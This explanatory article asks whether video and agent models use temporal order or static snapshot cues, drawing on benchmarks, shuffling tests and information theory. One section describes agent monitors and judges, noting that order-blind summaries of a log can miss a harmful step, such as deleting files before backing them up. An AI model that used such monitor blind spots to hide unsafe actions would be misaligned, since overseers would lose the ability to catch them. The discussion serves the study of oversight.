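# Do Sequence Models Use Temporal Dynamics or Static Snapshot Cues?

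## What does it mean for a model to use time?

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes ordered input, such as the frames of a video, the successive positions of a walking person, the entries of an event log, or the steps an AI agent takes on a computer. It can base its answer on how things change along the sequence or on something visible at a single moment. Both methods often produce the same correct answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

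*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a clip of someone in a swimming pool, with the swimmer masked out. A model can still name the action "swimming" because the pool is visible. Relying on the scene causes errors when the action doesn't match it, as when a model labels a man singing on a baseball field "playing baseball". To measure how well scenery alone predicts the action, Choi and colleagues took an image network trained to recognise places, put a linear classifier on top of it, and had it name the actions in UCF-101, a standard set of 13,320 clips in 101 classes. It got 59.7% right, compared with 1.0% for random guessing.

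Models have continued to rely on the background since 2019. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used clips that place a person from one video on the background of another. Given five options, InternVL3-78B (a language model that also accepts video) chose the person's action for 45.7% of the clips and the background's action for 48.4%. Larger models in the same family recognised the person's action more often but made about as many background errors. Giving the model more frames improved its recognition of the person's action and reduced its background errors.

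The pool is a static cue, meaning information present in a single snapshot. A snapshot is one frame of a video, or one step or the end state of an agent's run. Temporal dynamics is the information in the change, order or timing of a sequence. Static cues are real evidence, since people usually swim in pools. When Zhou and colleagues trained an older kind of action classifier on people cut out of their backgrounds, its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 23.3% on the swapped clips but fell from 49.9% to 23.5% on ordinary clips.

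### From videos to agents and their overseers

Movement tracks are the opposite extreme from the pool. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) describe Johansson's point-light experiments, in which viewers saw only dots placed at a person's joints. Viewers could recognise an action from the moving dots, but a single frame of them is hard to interpret.

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or sending requests. Its trajectory is the record of its actions and what it observed after each one. *AgentCanary* (2026) defines the trajectory as an ordered sequence of user queries, tool calls, tool results and agent replies, along with system-level observations such as changes to files. Each tool call may change the state of the computer, so the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on what came before it.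 *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) places many agent failures in the trajectory, where a check of the final output can miss them.

An overseer is a model or program that judges an agent's behaviour, either during the run (a monitor) or by reading the record afterwards (a judge). The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) holds back each tool call, works out the state that would follow, and blocks the call if a policy forbids that state.

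In the formal set-up of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), every monitor has access to the entire trace, but a particular design may base its verdict on only part of it. The overseer in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) reduces part of its evidence, the log so far, to 31 counts, rates and indicators, which cover things like execution errors and repeated actions. A count of errors can reveal trouble that no single step shows, but it is the same whatever order the steps are in.

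### How a transformer receives order

Most current language and video models are transformers, which combine information across a sequence using self-attention. For each item in the input, such as a word or a patch of a frame, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the item's query with the keys of all the items, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. None of this arithmetic uses the items' positions, and the average doesn't depend on the order in which the values are added.

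The mathematical name for indifference to order is permutation invariance. A function f is permutation-invariant, in the definition *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) gives, if

f(x₁, …, x_M) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(M))

for every reordering π of the M inputs. *Deep Sets* (2017) builds a network of this kind in the plainest way, by transforming each element separately, adding up the results and processing the sum. Self-attention produces one output per item, so strictly it has a sister property, equivariance: shuffle the inputs and the same outputs come back, shuffled in the same way. Average those outputs into a single answer and the answer is permutation-invariant.

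The usual remedy is a positional encoding, a signal that marks each item's position. In the simplest version, which the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes, the network adds a vector eᵢ to the item xᵢ at position i before attention begins. The same frame then has a slightly different representation at the start of a clip than at the end.

A transformer without positional encodings can still tell order if it has more than one layer and a causal mask, the rule in most language models that each item may attend only to itself and the items before it. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer without encodings cannot tell order when its attention scores depend only on the items' content, but the proof leaves out the mask. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains what the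 mask changes. For the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c, the third position in the first layer averages over the same three items, so a one-layer model gives the same output there. But the first position can attend only to a in one case and only to b in the other, so its output differs, and a second layer carries that difference to every later position. Irie reports that language models with 12 or more layers perform well without encodings, though adding them often helps in practice.

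So a model may still detect order after its positional encodings are deleted. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2022) introduces an "atemporal probe" designed to prevent this. The probe is a small transformer that receives shuffled frames with no positional encodings or any other sign of when each frame occurred, and it must pick one frame to answer from. In ordinary models, training determines whether the model uses the order information that the encodings provide.

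### The information ladder

One can sort tasks by how much of the sequence a perfect reader would need. The reader starts with almost nothing and climbs:

1. nothing but the question (with its answer options, if it has any);
2. one snapshot;
3. the bag, which is all the frames or steps with their order removed;
4. the ordered sequence.

Information theory puts numbers on the rungs. Write Y for the right answer, X for the ordered sequence and B for its bag. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the answer in bits; an even choice between two answers is one bit. The mutual information I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the amount of that uncertainty which disappears, on average, once the reader knows X. Knowing X amounts to knowing the bag and also its order, and the chain rule for mutual information, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives, lets one count the two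 in turn:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; order | B)

The left side is everything the sequence reveals about the answer. I(Y; B) is what the contents reveal when the reader has no idea what came first. I(Y; order | B) is what the order adds for a reader who already has all the contents. (If the question varies from item to item, every term is conditional on the question.)

The order term can be zero even for a long sequence. In an exercise from Tulsiani, someone picks one of two biased coins and tosses it n times, and the reader has to work out which coin it was. Once the number of heads is known, the order of the tosses adds no information about the coin.

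If S is a snapshot drawn at random from the bag, the data-processing inequality gives I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; B), because a random draw cannot add information that the bag lacked. The bag's term splits in turn into I(Y; S) + I(Y; B | S), where the second term is the information the other moments add to the first. That term can be large even when order carries no information about Y. Suppose a lamp shines red or green at random in each of two frames, and Y is whether the colours match. Either frame alone gives no information about Y, but both together determine it, whichever came first. A gain from using many frames instead of one therefore doesn't show that order mattered. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues make the same point about video, noting that cutting a clip to one frame removes appearance information as well as temporal information.

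The inequality applies only to a random snapshot, and this limit matters in practice. A snapshot from a known position, such as the last frame, also carries some information about order, so it can be more informative than the whole unordered bag.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a three-frame clip shows a door either opening (closed, ajar, open) or closing (open, ajar, closed), with equal probability, and nothing else in the picture reveals the direction. Both clips contain the same three frames, so I(Y; B) = 0 and a reader who sees only the bag is right 50% of the time. A reader who sees one random frame is also right 50% of the time. A reader who sees the ordered clip is always right, and the one bit of information is all in the order term. But a reader who sees only the last frame, and knows it is the last, is also always right, because the door ends open only if it was opening.

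The agent has to clear out a folder, and its log is equally likely to read "list, back up, delete, verify" or "list, delete, back up, verify". The first run is sound, but the second deletes the files before backing them up. Both runs contain the same bag of actions, begin with "list" and end with "verify". A classifier that uses only the bag, the first action or the last action therefore gets 50% accuracy, while one that uses the order gets 100%.

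| What the reader has | Door | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 50% | 50% |
| One random snapshot | 50% | 50% |
| The first snapshot, marked as first | 100% | 50% |
| The second snapshot, marked as second | 50% | 100% |
| The last snapshot, marked as last | 100% | 50% |
| The bag | 50% | 50% |
| The ordered sequence | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row shows that the agent example is fragile. A reader who knows they are looking at step two can detect the fault from that step alone. If the runs varied in length, so that the backup and the deletion could fall anywhere, position would stop helping and the reader would have to compare the two steps. The example also assumes a log of bare action names. In a full trajectory, the late backup would probably return an error or an empty archive, which is a static cue.

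A cue can also add bits of information without improving accuracy, though this doesn't happen in these even splits. If one run in ten is faulty, a cue that raises the chance of a fault to four in ten carries information, but the best guess is still "not faulty", so accuracy doesn't change.

### The task and the model

A task needs order if knowing the order would improve predictions made from the full, unordered set of inputs. This depends on the data, whereas whether a model uses order depends on the model's computation. A model may ignore order on a task that needs it, and score badly, or follow the order closely on a task where the unordered inputs would have been enough.

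A high score doesn't show whether a model uses temporal dynamics or static cues. A model could get 95% on clips of household actions by following the movement, or by recognizing a kitchen or bathroom and inferring the action from the room.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a toy example. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three rules also work on new pictures made the same way, so such pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network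 did no better than chance, which showed that it had learned location. Location was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Similarly, more clips of swimmers in pools would not show whether the swimming model recognizes swimming or only the pool. The test needs clips that show a pool without swimming, or swimming without a pool.

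Poor performance is ambiguous too. A model that fails on the door clips may be unable to detect the temporal order they contain. For this reason, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues used human viewers to identify order-dependent actions, rather than measuring how much a network's performance drops when its frames are shuffled.

A score does prove that a model's answers depend on information about order if it reliably beats the best accuracy possible from the bag alone. In the door example that ceiling is 50%, which we know because we constructed the example. For real data nobody knows the ceiling, and the practical substitute is to try many restricted readers and keep the most accurate. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 115 video benchmarks, with readers that get the answer options alone, then the question, and so on up to a shuffled or truncated video. It subtracts the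 strongest reader's accuracy from the model's. Song, Xu and colleagues note that the remaining difference rules out only the shortcuts they tested; a better reader could shrink it.

The decomposition also assumes unlimited computing power, but a real model may not be able to extract all the information in a sequence. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, though it is useless to anyone without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of information that depends on what the observer can compute, and Hewitt and colleagues extend it to information beyond a baseline. With the bag as the baseline, this gives the order term for a model with limited computing power. The data-processing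 inequality doesn't have to hold for such a model, so it can do better on one clear frame than on the entire clip.

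## How much can a model answer from a single snapshot?

One way to find out how much of a sequence a test requires is to run the same model again on less of it. A blind baseline removes the video and leaves the question and its answer options. A single-frame baseline adds one snapshot. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, subtracts the single-frame score from the full one to get the multi-frame gain:

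multi-frame gain = accuracy(full sequence) − accuracy(one snapshot)

A model that gets 60% with the whole video and 45% with one frame has a gain of 15 points.

For the blind baseline, researchers often give the model a blank picture in place of the video. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, uses a black screen, and Ok and Lee (2025), in *TempCore*, use a plain grey image. The model can then score only through luck, the wording of the question or general knowledge of what usually happens. Sometimes it still scores nearly as well as it does with the video. Lee tested LLaVA-Video-7B on MVBench, a widely used set of video questions. On 50 questions about scene transitions, the model got 94% right with the video and 86% with the black screen. On 50 questions about changes of state, it got 56% with the video and 28% with the black screen. Lee's explanation is that the scene-transition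 questions name what they ask about, whereas a model has to see a change of state.

Paired questions remove most of this advantage. *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) uses 500 pairs of short videos whose captions contain the same words in a different order. For example, a man eats and then watches TV in one video, and watches TV and then eats in the other. A model gets a point only if it picks the right caption for both videos. Random guessing scores 25%, but GPT-4o scored 10% without frames because it tended to choose the likelier caption both times and so got one video wrong. It scored 28.2% with one frame and 53.6% with eight.

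### Which frame to show

The single-frame score also depends on which frame the model gets.

| Snapshot | What it can give away | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random frame | The scene, the objects, a posture | The decisive moment, if the draw is unlucky |
| Middle frame | Often the action in progress | How the clip starts and ends |
| First frame | Which event came first | Everything that follows |
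| Last frame | The outcome | How it came about |
| One frame repeated to fill the clip | Whatever that frame gives away | Movement, which the model may expect |
| Frame chosen by a learned selector | The most useful single view | Most of what takes two moments to see |

Rahman repeated the first frame, which helps with the order questions in TempCompass because it reveals which event came first. TempCompass is a benchmark with separate questions on action, speed, direction, change and order. On the order questions, Qwen3-VL models averaged 9 points more with the repeated first frame than with all the frames in shuffled order, and Molmo2 models averaged 4 points more. The multi-frame gain therefore understates how much the order questions depend on the rest of the clip.

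The ends of a clip can reveal the answer in another way. In *TempCloze* (2026), the model has to pick the missing middle of a video from four candidates, and the right one might begin with a frame that resembles the last frame before the gap. An image-similarity model that compared only these edge frames gave the right candidate a probability slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so the edges sometimes decide a question, but not often.

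### Missing motion or missing frames?

Repeating a frame keeps the input at the length the model expects, but a frozen clip is unlike anything the model trained on. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) showed how much this can distort the result in *What Makes a Video a Video*. They tested C3D, which reads clips of 16 frames and has filters that span several frames, as the best-performing networks did at the time. On UCF-101, C3D named the action in 79% of clips, but in only 54% when every clip was 16 copies of one frame. On Kinetics, a set of about 306,000 videos in 400 classes, accuracy fell from 47% to 31%.

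Freezing a clip removes its motion, but it also gives C3D unfamiliar input and may discard the one frame that shows the action clearly, so lost motion may not account for the whole 25-point drop on UCF-101. Huang and colleagues corrected for these two other effects in turn. They first trained a second network to turn a single frame into a 16-frame clip with plausible movement. This generator was trained to reproduce C3D's internal features, without action labels, and at test time it received only that frame from the real clip. It cut the gap on UCF-101 from 25 points to 9. They then added a selector, which tried different frames separately and kept the one that made C3D most confident. This reduced the gap to 6 points on UCF-101 and 5 on Kinetics.

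Without the real movement, accuracy fell by less than one point for about 40% of the classes in UCF-101 and 35% in Kinetics. Walking a dog was one of these classes, since the dog is visible in any frame. Accuracy still dropped for push-ups and juggling.

At most 6 points of C3D's accuracy come from the real motion in these clips, because some of the distortion probably remains. C3D could still respond strongly to motion, because the scenery may support the same answer.

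Both concerns raised in the C3D study have lasted, though the model itself is long out of date. Rahman keeps the timestamp beside a lone frame because a frame without one is unusual input for some current models. The year after the study, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found that video models ranked differently on their set of order-dependent actions than on the full datasets.

### The best single frame

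By 2022 much of the field had moved from naming actions to answering questions about longer events. The designers of the NExT-QA benchmark wanted questions about causes and temporal relations. Buch and colleagues suspected that many of these questions were still easy to answer from one well-chosen frame. They argued that testing with a random or middle frame would underestimate how often one frame is enough, because many frames are blurred or uninformative.

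The atemporal probe picks one frame from a shuffled set. It runs on top of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. CLIP encodes each frame separately, and its weights stay fixed. The probe passes on the chosen frame's encoding unchanged, and the answer is the option whose text lies closest to that frame in the shared space. Because no trainable part comes after the choice, the content of the answer has to come from CLIP's encoding of a single frame.

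| Benchmark | CLIP, one frame | Atemporal probe | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT-MC (choose the caption) | 84.8% | 93.2% | 92.1% (VideoCLIP) |
| How2QA (instructional videos) | 50.1% | 65.1% | 60.9% (HERO+) |
| NExT-QA (causes and temporal relations) | 43.7% | 49.2% | 50.4% (HGA with CLIP) |

The probe beat the video models on two benchmarks and came close on the third. A model could answer How2QA's counting questions from one frame that showed enough of the items, though these questions were often meant to make it track events.

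A selected frame is still more than a random snapshot, because the selector has processed the other frames. In the example of the lamp whose two colours may or may not match, a random frame gives 50% accuracy. Suppose instead that a selector always gives the reader the red frame when the colours differ. A green frame then always means a match, while a red frame means a mismatch two times out of three, and a reader who knows the rule gets 75%. The choice of frame carries information about both frames. Buch and colleagues used a small selector and kept everything after it fixed, which makes such a code hard to learn but not impossible.

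An oracle that chooses the frame by looking up the right answer overstates how much a model can answer from a single frame, because it can select lucky guesses. Huang and colleagues found that an oracle using one frame beat the full video on Kinetics by 11 points, though they could see nothing distinctive in the frames it picked. The problem is worse on four-option questions, where a model that guessed independently on each of 16 frames would be right at least once 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁶).

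Image models have improved since 2022, so the probe's scores from that year probably underestimate what one frame can provide. Ok and Lee tested questions individually with eight newer models, comparing each model's answers on the 32 frames most relevant to the question with its answers on the 32 least relevant. On NExT-QA, only 656 of 8,438 questions benefited clearly from the relevant frames. Across six benchmarks, between 5.5% and 31% of questions both needed visual input and depended on the choice of frames. However, both sets contain 32 frames, and in a short clip almost any 32 frames cover most of what happens. A question can therefore need several frames even if it doesn't matter which ones are chosen. Ok and Lee treat sensitivity to frame choice as necessary for temporal reasoning but not sufficient.

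### Training on one frame

Earlier studies had found that video models did much worse when trained on a single frame per video. Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, showed that this drop was largely avoidable. They trained their model on one random frame per video at each step. At test time, it combined 12 frames, or 32 for longer videos, without any information about their order. The model is not strictly a single-frame baseline, because its predictions used multiple frames.

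The main task was to find the video that fits a description. On DiDeMo, a set of 10,000 Flickr videos, the model ranked the right video first for 47.4% of descriptions. CLIP4Clip reached 42.8%, although it trained on 64 frames per video and was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, compared with 5 million for the model. On another dataset, MSR-VTT, CLIP4Clip was ahead by 42.0% to 36.8%. A version that Lei and colleagues trained on four frames with a temporal encoder scored only 1.8 points higher on DiDeMo.

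They then made a harder task from Something-Something, a dataset of clips of people handling objects. The descriptions left out the objects, as in "throwing something in the air and catching it". The one-frame model got 42.0% and the four-frame version got 77.0%. The four-frame model had more frames in training, a temporal encoder and an extra round of pre-training on video, so frame order can't explain the whole 35-point gap.

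More pre-training narrowed the gap between the single-frame and four-frame models on most tasks. Without pre-training, the four-frame model led by 6.1 points on MSR-VTT, and this lead shrank almost steadily as the pre-training data grew. Single frames now seem less sufficient on many tests. Song and colleagues (2026) checked 78 benchmarks and found that one frame came close to the reference score on only 8. On *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark designed to resist single-frame shortcuts, GPT-5 fell from 46.3% to 4.5%.

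### Splitting a model's dependence on video

Lee's 2026 study puts the baselines together. It measures dependence on video question by question: score the answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and subtract the black-screen result from the result with the video. A question gets +1 if the model needed the video to get it right, −1 if the model was right only without the video, and 0 if the video made no difference. The average over all questions is the accuracy with the video minus the blind accuracy. Lee divides that average into three parts:

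- spatial = accuracy(one frame) − accuracy(black screen)
- frame diversity = accuracy(shuffled frames) − accuracy(one frame)
- temporal = accuracy(original video) − accuracy(shuffled frames)

The single frame is a random one, repeated to fill the clip. The second and third parts together make up the multi-frame gain, and the third is the order gain. Lee ran 16 open-weight models on 600 questions from Video-MME, a general video benchmark. Four of them show the range (accuracies in per cent, parts in points):

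| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled | Original | Spatial | Frame diversity | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 9.2 | 14.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 | −0.8 |

For most models, the largest part came from seeing several different frames, regardless of order. Lee calls the temporal part approximately zero for all 16 models and concludes that no current architecture uses order at this sampling rate. This is too strong, because restoring the order gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B about 47 more correct answers out of 600, which is hard to attribute to chance. Lee's discussion is more careful and limits the claim to the quality of the benchmark.

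The sampling was also coarse, at one frame every four seconds and at most 32 frames, so a quick gesture might appear in one frame or none. Lee tested up to 24 frames per second, but those tests only compared the video with a black screen, which doesn't isolate the effect of frame order. The largest models ran in a compressed 4-bit form that seems to have damaged some of them. InternVL2-76B, for example, did worse with one real frame (28.0%) than with a black screen (35.7%).

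A single +1 is weak evidence that a question needs the video. Across three models, about 31% of the Video-MME questions got +1, but a model that guessed twice, independently, among four options would produce a +1 on 3/16 of questions, or 19%. Only 10.3% of questions got +1 from all three models.

Zero measured dependence on the video is also ambiguous, because a question can require the video and still be too hard for a model that has it. Questions labelled "temporal reasoning" depended least on the video, and Lee takes this as a sign that they don't test temporal understanding. But the three models got between 43% and 49% of them wrong both with and without the video, so these questions may instead be too hard for the models.

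### High and low single-frame scores

A high single-frame score shows that a model can pass the test without using dynamics. A model given the whole video may still use them, because a clip may contain the answer in both the scenery and the movement.

On NExT-QA, HGA, a video model that receives motion features, scored 49.7% without the CLIP features, half a point more than the atemporal probe. Buch and colleagues then used the confidence and agreement of several probes to pick out the questions that one frame probably couldn't answer. On this subset, the probe scored 20.2%, about the same as guessing, and HGA scored 44.1%. The probe did so badly partly because of how they chose the questions. But HGA kept most of its accuracy on them, so the two models had reached nearly equal totals by answering different questions correctly.

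A model may score low on a single frame for reasons other than needing frame order. The input may be unfamiliar, the frame may miss the key moment, or the question may need several frames in any order. Rahman's results on speed questions fit the last explanation. Both model families scored 11 points higher with the full video than with a single frame, but shuffling the frames lowered scores by only 5 points for Molmo2 models and 1 point for Qwen3-VL models. *Video-HOCA* (2026), a benchmark about physical anomalies in videos, reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-122B. The model scored lower on every task that relied heavily on reasoning when it saw only the middle frame. Shuffling 16 frames barely affected its scores on two of the tasks, though it clearly lowered its score on one part of another.

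## What do shuffling and reversing the input show?

Shuffling a clip removes the order of its frames but keeps the frames themselves, so it compares the ordered sequence with the bag. Researchers also use other perturbations, some of them milder. On a clip of six frames they work like this:

| Perturbation | Frames 1 2 3 4 5 6 become | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 4 1 6 2 5 3 | Every frame | Order, and movement from one frame to the next |
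| Shuffle within blocks of three | 2 1 3 5 6 4 | Every frame, and the rough order of events | Movement inside each block |
| Reversal | 6 5 4 3 2 1 | Every frame, its neighbours and the speed of movement | The direction of time |
| Freezing | 3 3 3 3 3 3 | One frame | Everything else |

Comparing the two kinds of shuffle helps show whether a model relies on order over short or long spans. If it loses accuracy when frames move only within their blocks, it was probably relying on short movements. Any further loss under a full shuffle suggests that it used the order of longer events.

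A full shuffle also breaks up individual events, so it can lower accuracy even on some questions that don't depend on the order of events. A video of someone clapping three times still shows three claps when reversed, but a full shuffle scatters the frames of each clap. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, shuffling cut Qwen 3.6-27B's accuracy on counting questions from 21.4% to 11.0%. On questions that depend on whether a brief event is visible at all, accuracy went from 28.9% to 29.6%.

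*Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) develops measures of how realistic human movement looks in generated video. It varies the strength of its perturbations by shuffling, reversing or freezing from 10% to 100% of a clip. One of its measures is meant to rise when movement becomes less smooth, but it doesn't detect freezing, because identical neighbouring frames look perfectly smooth.

A full shuffle can do more than remove order when one frame has a special role. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) tests video detectors, which locate objects in a target frame, usually the last one. A full shuffle moves that frame, so the study also tests shuffling every frame except the last. If accuracy drops, the order of the earlier frames mattered. If it stays high, the detector relies mostly on the target frame.

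### Order gain and the choice of permutation

The usual measure is the order gain:

order gain = accuracy(ordered sequence) − accuracy(shuffled sequence)

For the door that either opens or closes over three frames, a perfect reader answers "opening" whenever the closed door comes before the open one, and gets every ordered clip right. Three of the six possible frame orders keep the closed and open doors in their original order, so the reader gets 50% on randomly shuffled clips, and the order gain is 50 points.

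That figure is an average over permutations, and a single permutation can be very misleading. Suppose the experimenter swaps the first two frames of every clip. "Closed, ajar, open" becomes "ajar, closed, open", the reader still answers correctly, and the order gain is zero. Another permutation would give a gain of 100 points. Drawing a new permutation for each clip avoids these extremes, and repeating the test with several random seeds shows how much the result still varies.

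The problem is worse for short clips, because a random shuffle leaves two frames in their original order half the time, and Qwen3-VL received only two frames from some of the clips in Rahman's TempCompass tests. Rahman ran the main shuffled conditions with three seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of up to 1.2 points across seeds. He therefore treats differences below about 2.5 points in a benchmark's total as noise from the shuffling.

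Running more seeds doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. To account for this, *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) compares answers to the same questions with ordered and shuffled input, then recomputes the difference on many random resamples of the source videos. Resampling whole videos is sensible because questions about the same video tend to be easy or hard together.

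The study also describes the difference as a net advantage, in which opposite changes cancel out. If shuffling turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the order gain is zero even though order affected at least 20 answers. Counting changed answers would reveal this, but most studies report only the accuracies.

### Shuffling at test time or in training as well

If an experimenter trains a model on normal clips and shuffles them only for the test, the result shows whether that particular model depends on order. To find out how well a model can do the task without order, the experimenter can shuffle the training clips too.

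Lee, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Understanding for Video Question Answering via Decoupling Spatial-Temporal Modeling*, make this distinction to defend their choice of test-time shuffling. A model that never saw ordered clips, they argue, can reveal how much of a task is solvable from spatial information or dataset bias, but not whether an existing model can handle time. They tested two video models, Just-Ask and VIOLET, on AGQA 2.0, a set of 2.27 million questions about 9,600 videos. Over all questions, shuffling lowered Just-Ask from 51.3% to 47.7% and left VIOLET at about 49.2%. The scores by question type are more informative (accuracies in per cent):

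| Question type | Just-Ask, ordered | Just-Ask, shuffled | VIOLET, ordered | VIOLET, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with an object before or after an action | 68.8 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Sequencing | 67.0 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Whether something occurs | 59.4 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 54.6 |

A before-or-after question has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Just-Ask could answer many of these questions, but shuffling the frames reduced its accuracy to about 50%. VIOLET was already at that level with the frames in order, so we can't tell from its zero drop whether the questions need order. Just-Ask's accuracy fell only slightly overall, but it fell 18 points on the questions most concerned with order. Lee and colleagues suggest that VIOLET receives too few frames to capture what happens in a whole video.

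VIOLET also shows no drop on the "state transition" questions of another benchmark, TGIF-QA, but its accuracy there is high, at 95.3% with ordered frames and 95.4% with shuffled ones. Since the model can answer 95% of these questions from shuffled frames, they rarely require frame order, even if they were designed to.

Low accuracy on shuffled clips is harder to interpret, because the model has never seen such input. Retraining helps to separate the possible causes. Let M be a model trained on ordered clips, and M′ the same kind of model trained on shuffled ones. Then the test-time order gain splits into two parts:

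M(ordered) − M(shuffled) = [M(ordered) − M′(shuffled)] + [M′(shuffled) − M(shuffled)]

The part M(ordered) − M′(shuffled) measures what order still adds after the network is retrained on shuffled frames. The part M′(shuffled) − M(shuffled) measures what this retraining recovers. It includes losses caused by unfamiliar input and losses on any questions where M relied on order even though the unordered frames would have been enough.

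### Shuffled clips for human viewers

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues showed people shuffled clips to find which actions people need frame order to recognize. In their first attempts, the shuffled clips were unfamiliar input for people, as they can be for models. Shuffled video is uncomfortable to watch, and the visual system tries to join the frames into movement, so viewers see false motion instead of none.

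They solved this with a display that has room for two frames side by side. Frames appear alternately on the left and right, starting on the left, while the other half is black. This removes any impression of movement, real or false, and viewers see something like a slide show.

Each viewer chose the action from 5 to 15 similar ones, such as different kinds of cooking, and saw between 15 and 30 videos per class. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues kept the classes that people recognised more than 70% of the time in normal video, if shuffling lowered that rate by more than 40 points for Kinetics or 60 points for Something-Something. They also kept the classes that viewers often gave as wrong answers, since a test that includes opening is of little use unless it also includes closing. This produced 50 "temporal classes", 32 from Kinetics and 18 from Something-Something.

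Ski jumping had the largest drop, at 73 points, because viewers mistook it for other kinds of skiing. Playing cards dropped 67 points, mostly because viewers mistook it for shuffling cards. In both cases, the confused actions share the same setting and objects. Only a small share of classes in either dataset needed frame order, even though the designers of Something-Something had tried to stop objects from giving the action away.

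The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and the figures for single classes are rough because some classes have as few as 15 videos. A network might also find clues in the shuffled frames that people miss. Still, a network trained on the temporal classes lost much more accuracy when the test frames were shuffled than one trained on 50 classes that people recognised easily from shuffled frames. So a network may respond weakly to shuffling because its training data could mostly be classified without frame order.

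### Free throws with and without the jersey

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the second kind of test, with shuffling in training as well, in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*. They collected 4,583 clips of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws and trained video models to name the player. Since every player performs the same action, a model has to identify players by how they look or how they shoot. One set of models received the player's full appearance, and another received only a moving silhouette, rescaled so that it revealed little about height.

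For two of the video models, they also trained and tested versions on clips with shuffled frames. In a separate test with ordered frames, players wore different jerseys in the training and test clips. The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

| Model and input | Ordered | Trained and tested on shuffled | Ordered, different jerseys |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEV2, full appearance | 98.0 | 96.9 | 1.3 |
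| VideoMAEV2, silhouette | 95.5 | 43.8 | 84.4 |
| UniFormerV2, full appearance | 97.5 | 93.9 | 22.9 |
| UniFormerV2, silhouette | 95.7 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

Shuffling hardly affects models trained on clips with full appearance. The last column suggests that this is because they identify players largely by their jerseys, which look the same in any order. These clips contain all the movement that the silhouettes do, but a static cue is enough to do well in training. When that cue is removed, shuffling hurts the same architectures much more.

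Lei and colleagues conclude that the silhouette models rely on the order of the movement, but the size of the drop also depends on the model. On the same shuffled clips, VideoMAEV2 lost 52 points and UniFormerV2 only 15. The shuffled clips must therefore contain enough information for at least 80.8% accuracy, and VideoMAEV2 did not use much of it. VideoMAEV2 starts by merging neighbouring frames in pairs, and after a shuffle those pairs contain unrelated poses, which may explain part of its larger drop.

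DINOv3, an image model trained on the same silhouette frames as separate still pictures, reached 90.4% accuracy, and 77.2% from the first frame alone. That leaves less than 10 points of accuracy that could require frame order. A retrained model's score is only a lower bound on the accuracy possible from unordered frames, and DINOv3 raised that bound from 80.8% to 90.4%.

### Several frames in any order

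Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of shuffling and freezing test clips on the same video models in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* They kept each model fixed and trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal features, to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. Then, without retraining anything, they either shuffled the frames of each test clip or replaced them all with a single frame chosen at random from the clip.

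One of their benchmarks, IntPhys2, groups its clips into scenes, each with two possible clips and two impossible ones. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get a higher plausibility score than both impossible clips. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. For V-JEPA 2.1, a model trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, the results on IntPhys2 were:

| Probe | Ordered | Shuffled | One frame repeated |
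|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% |
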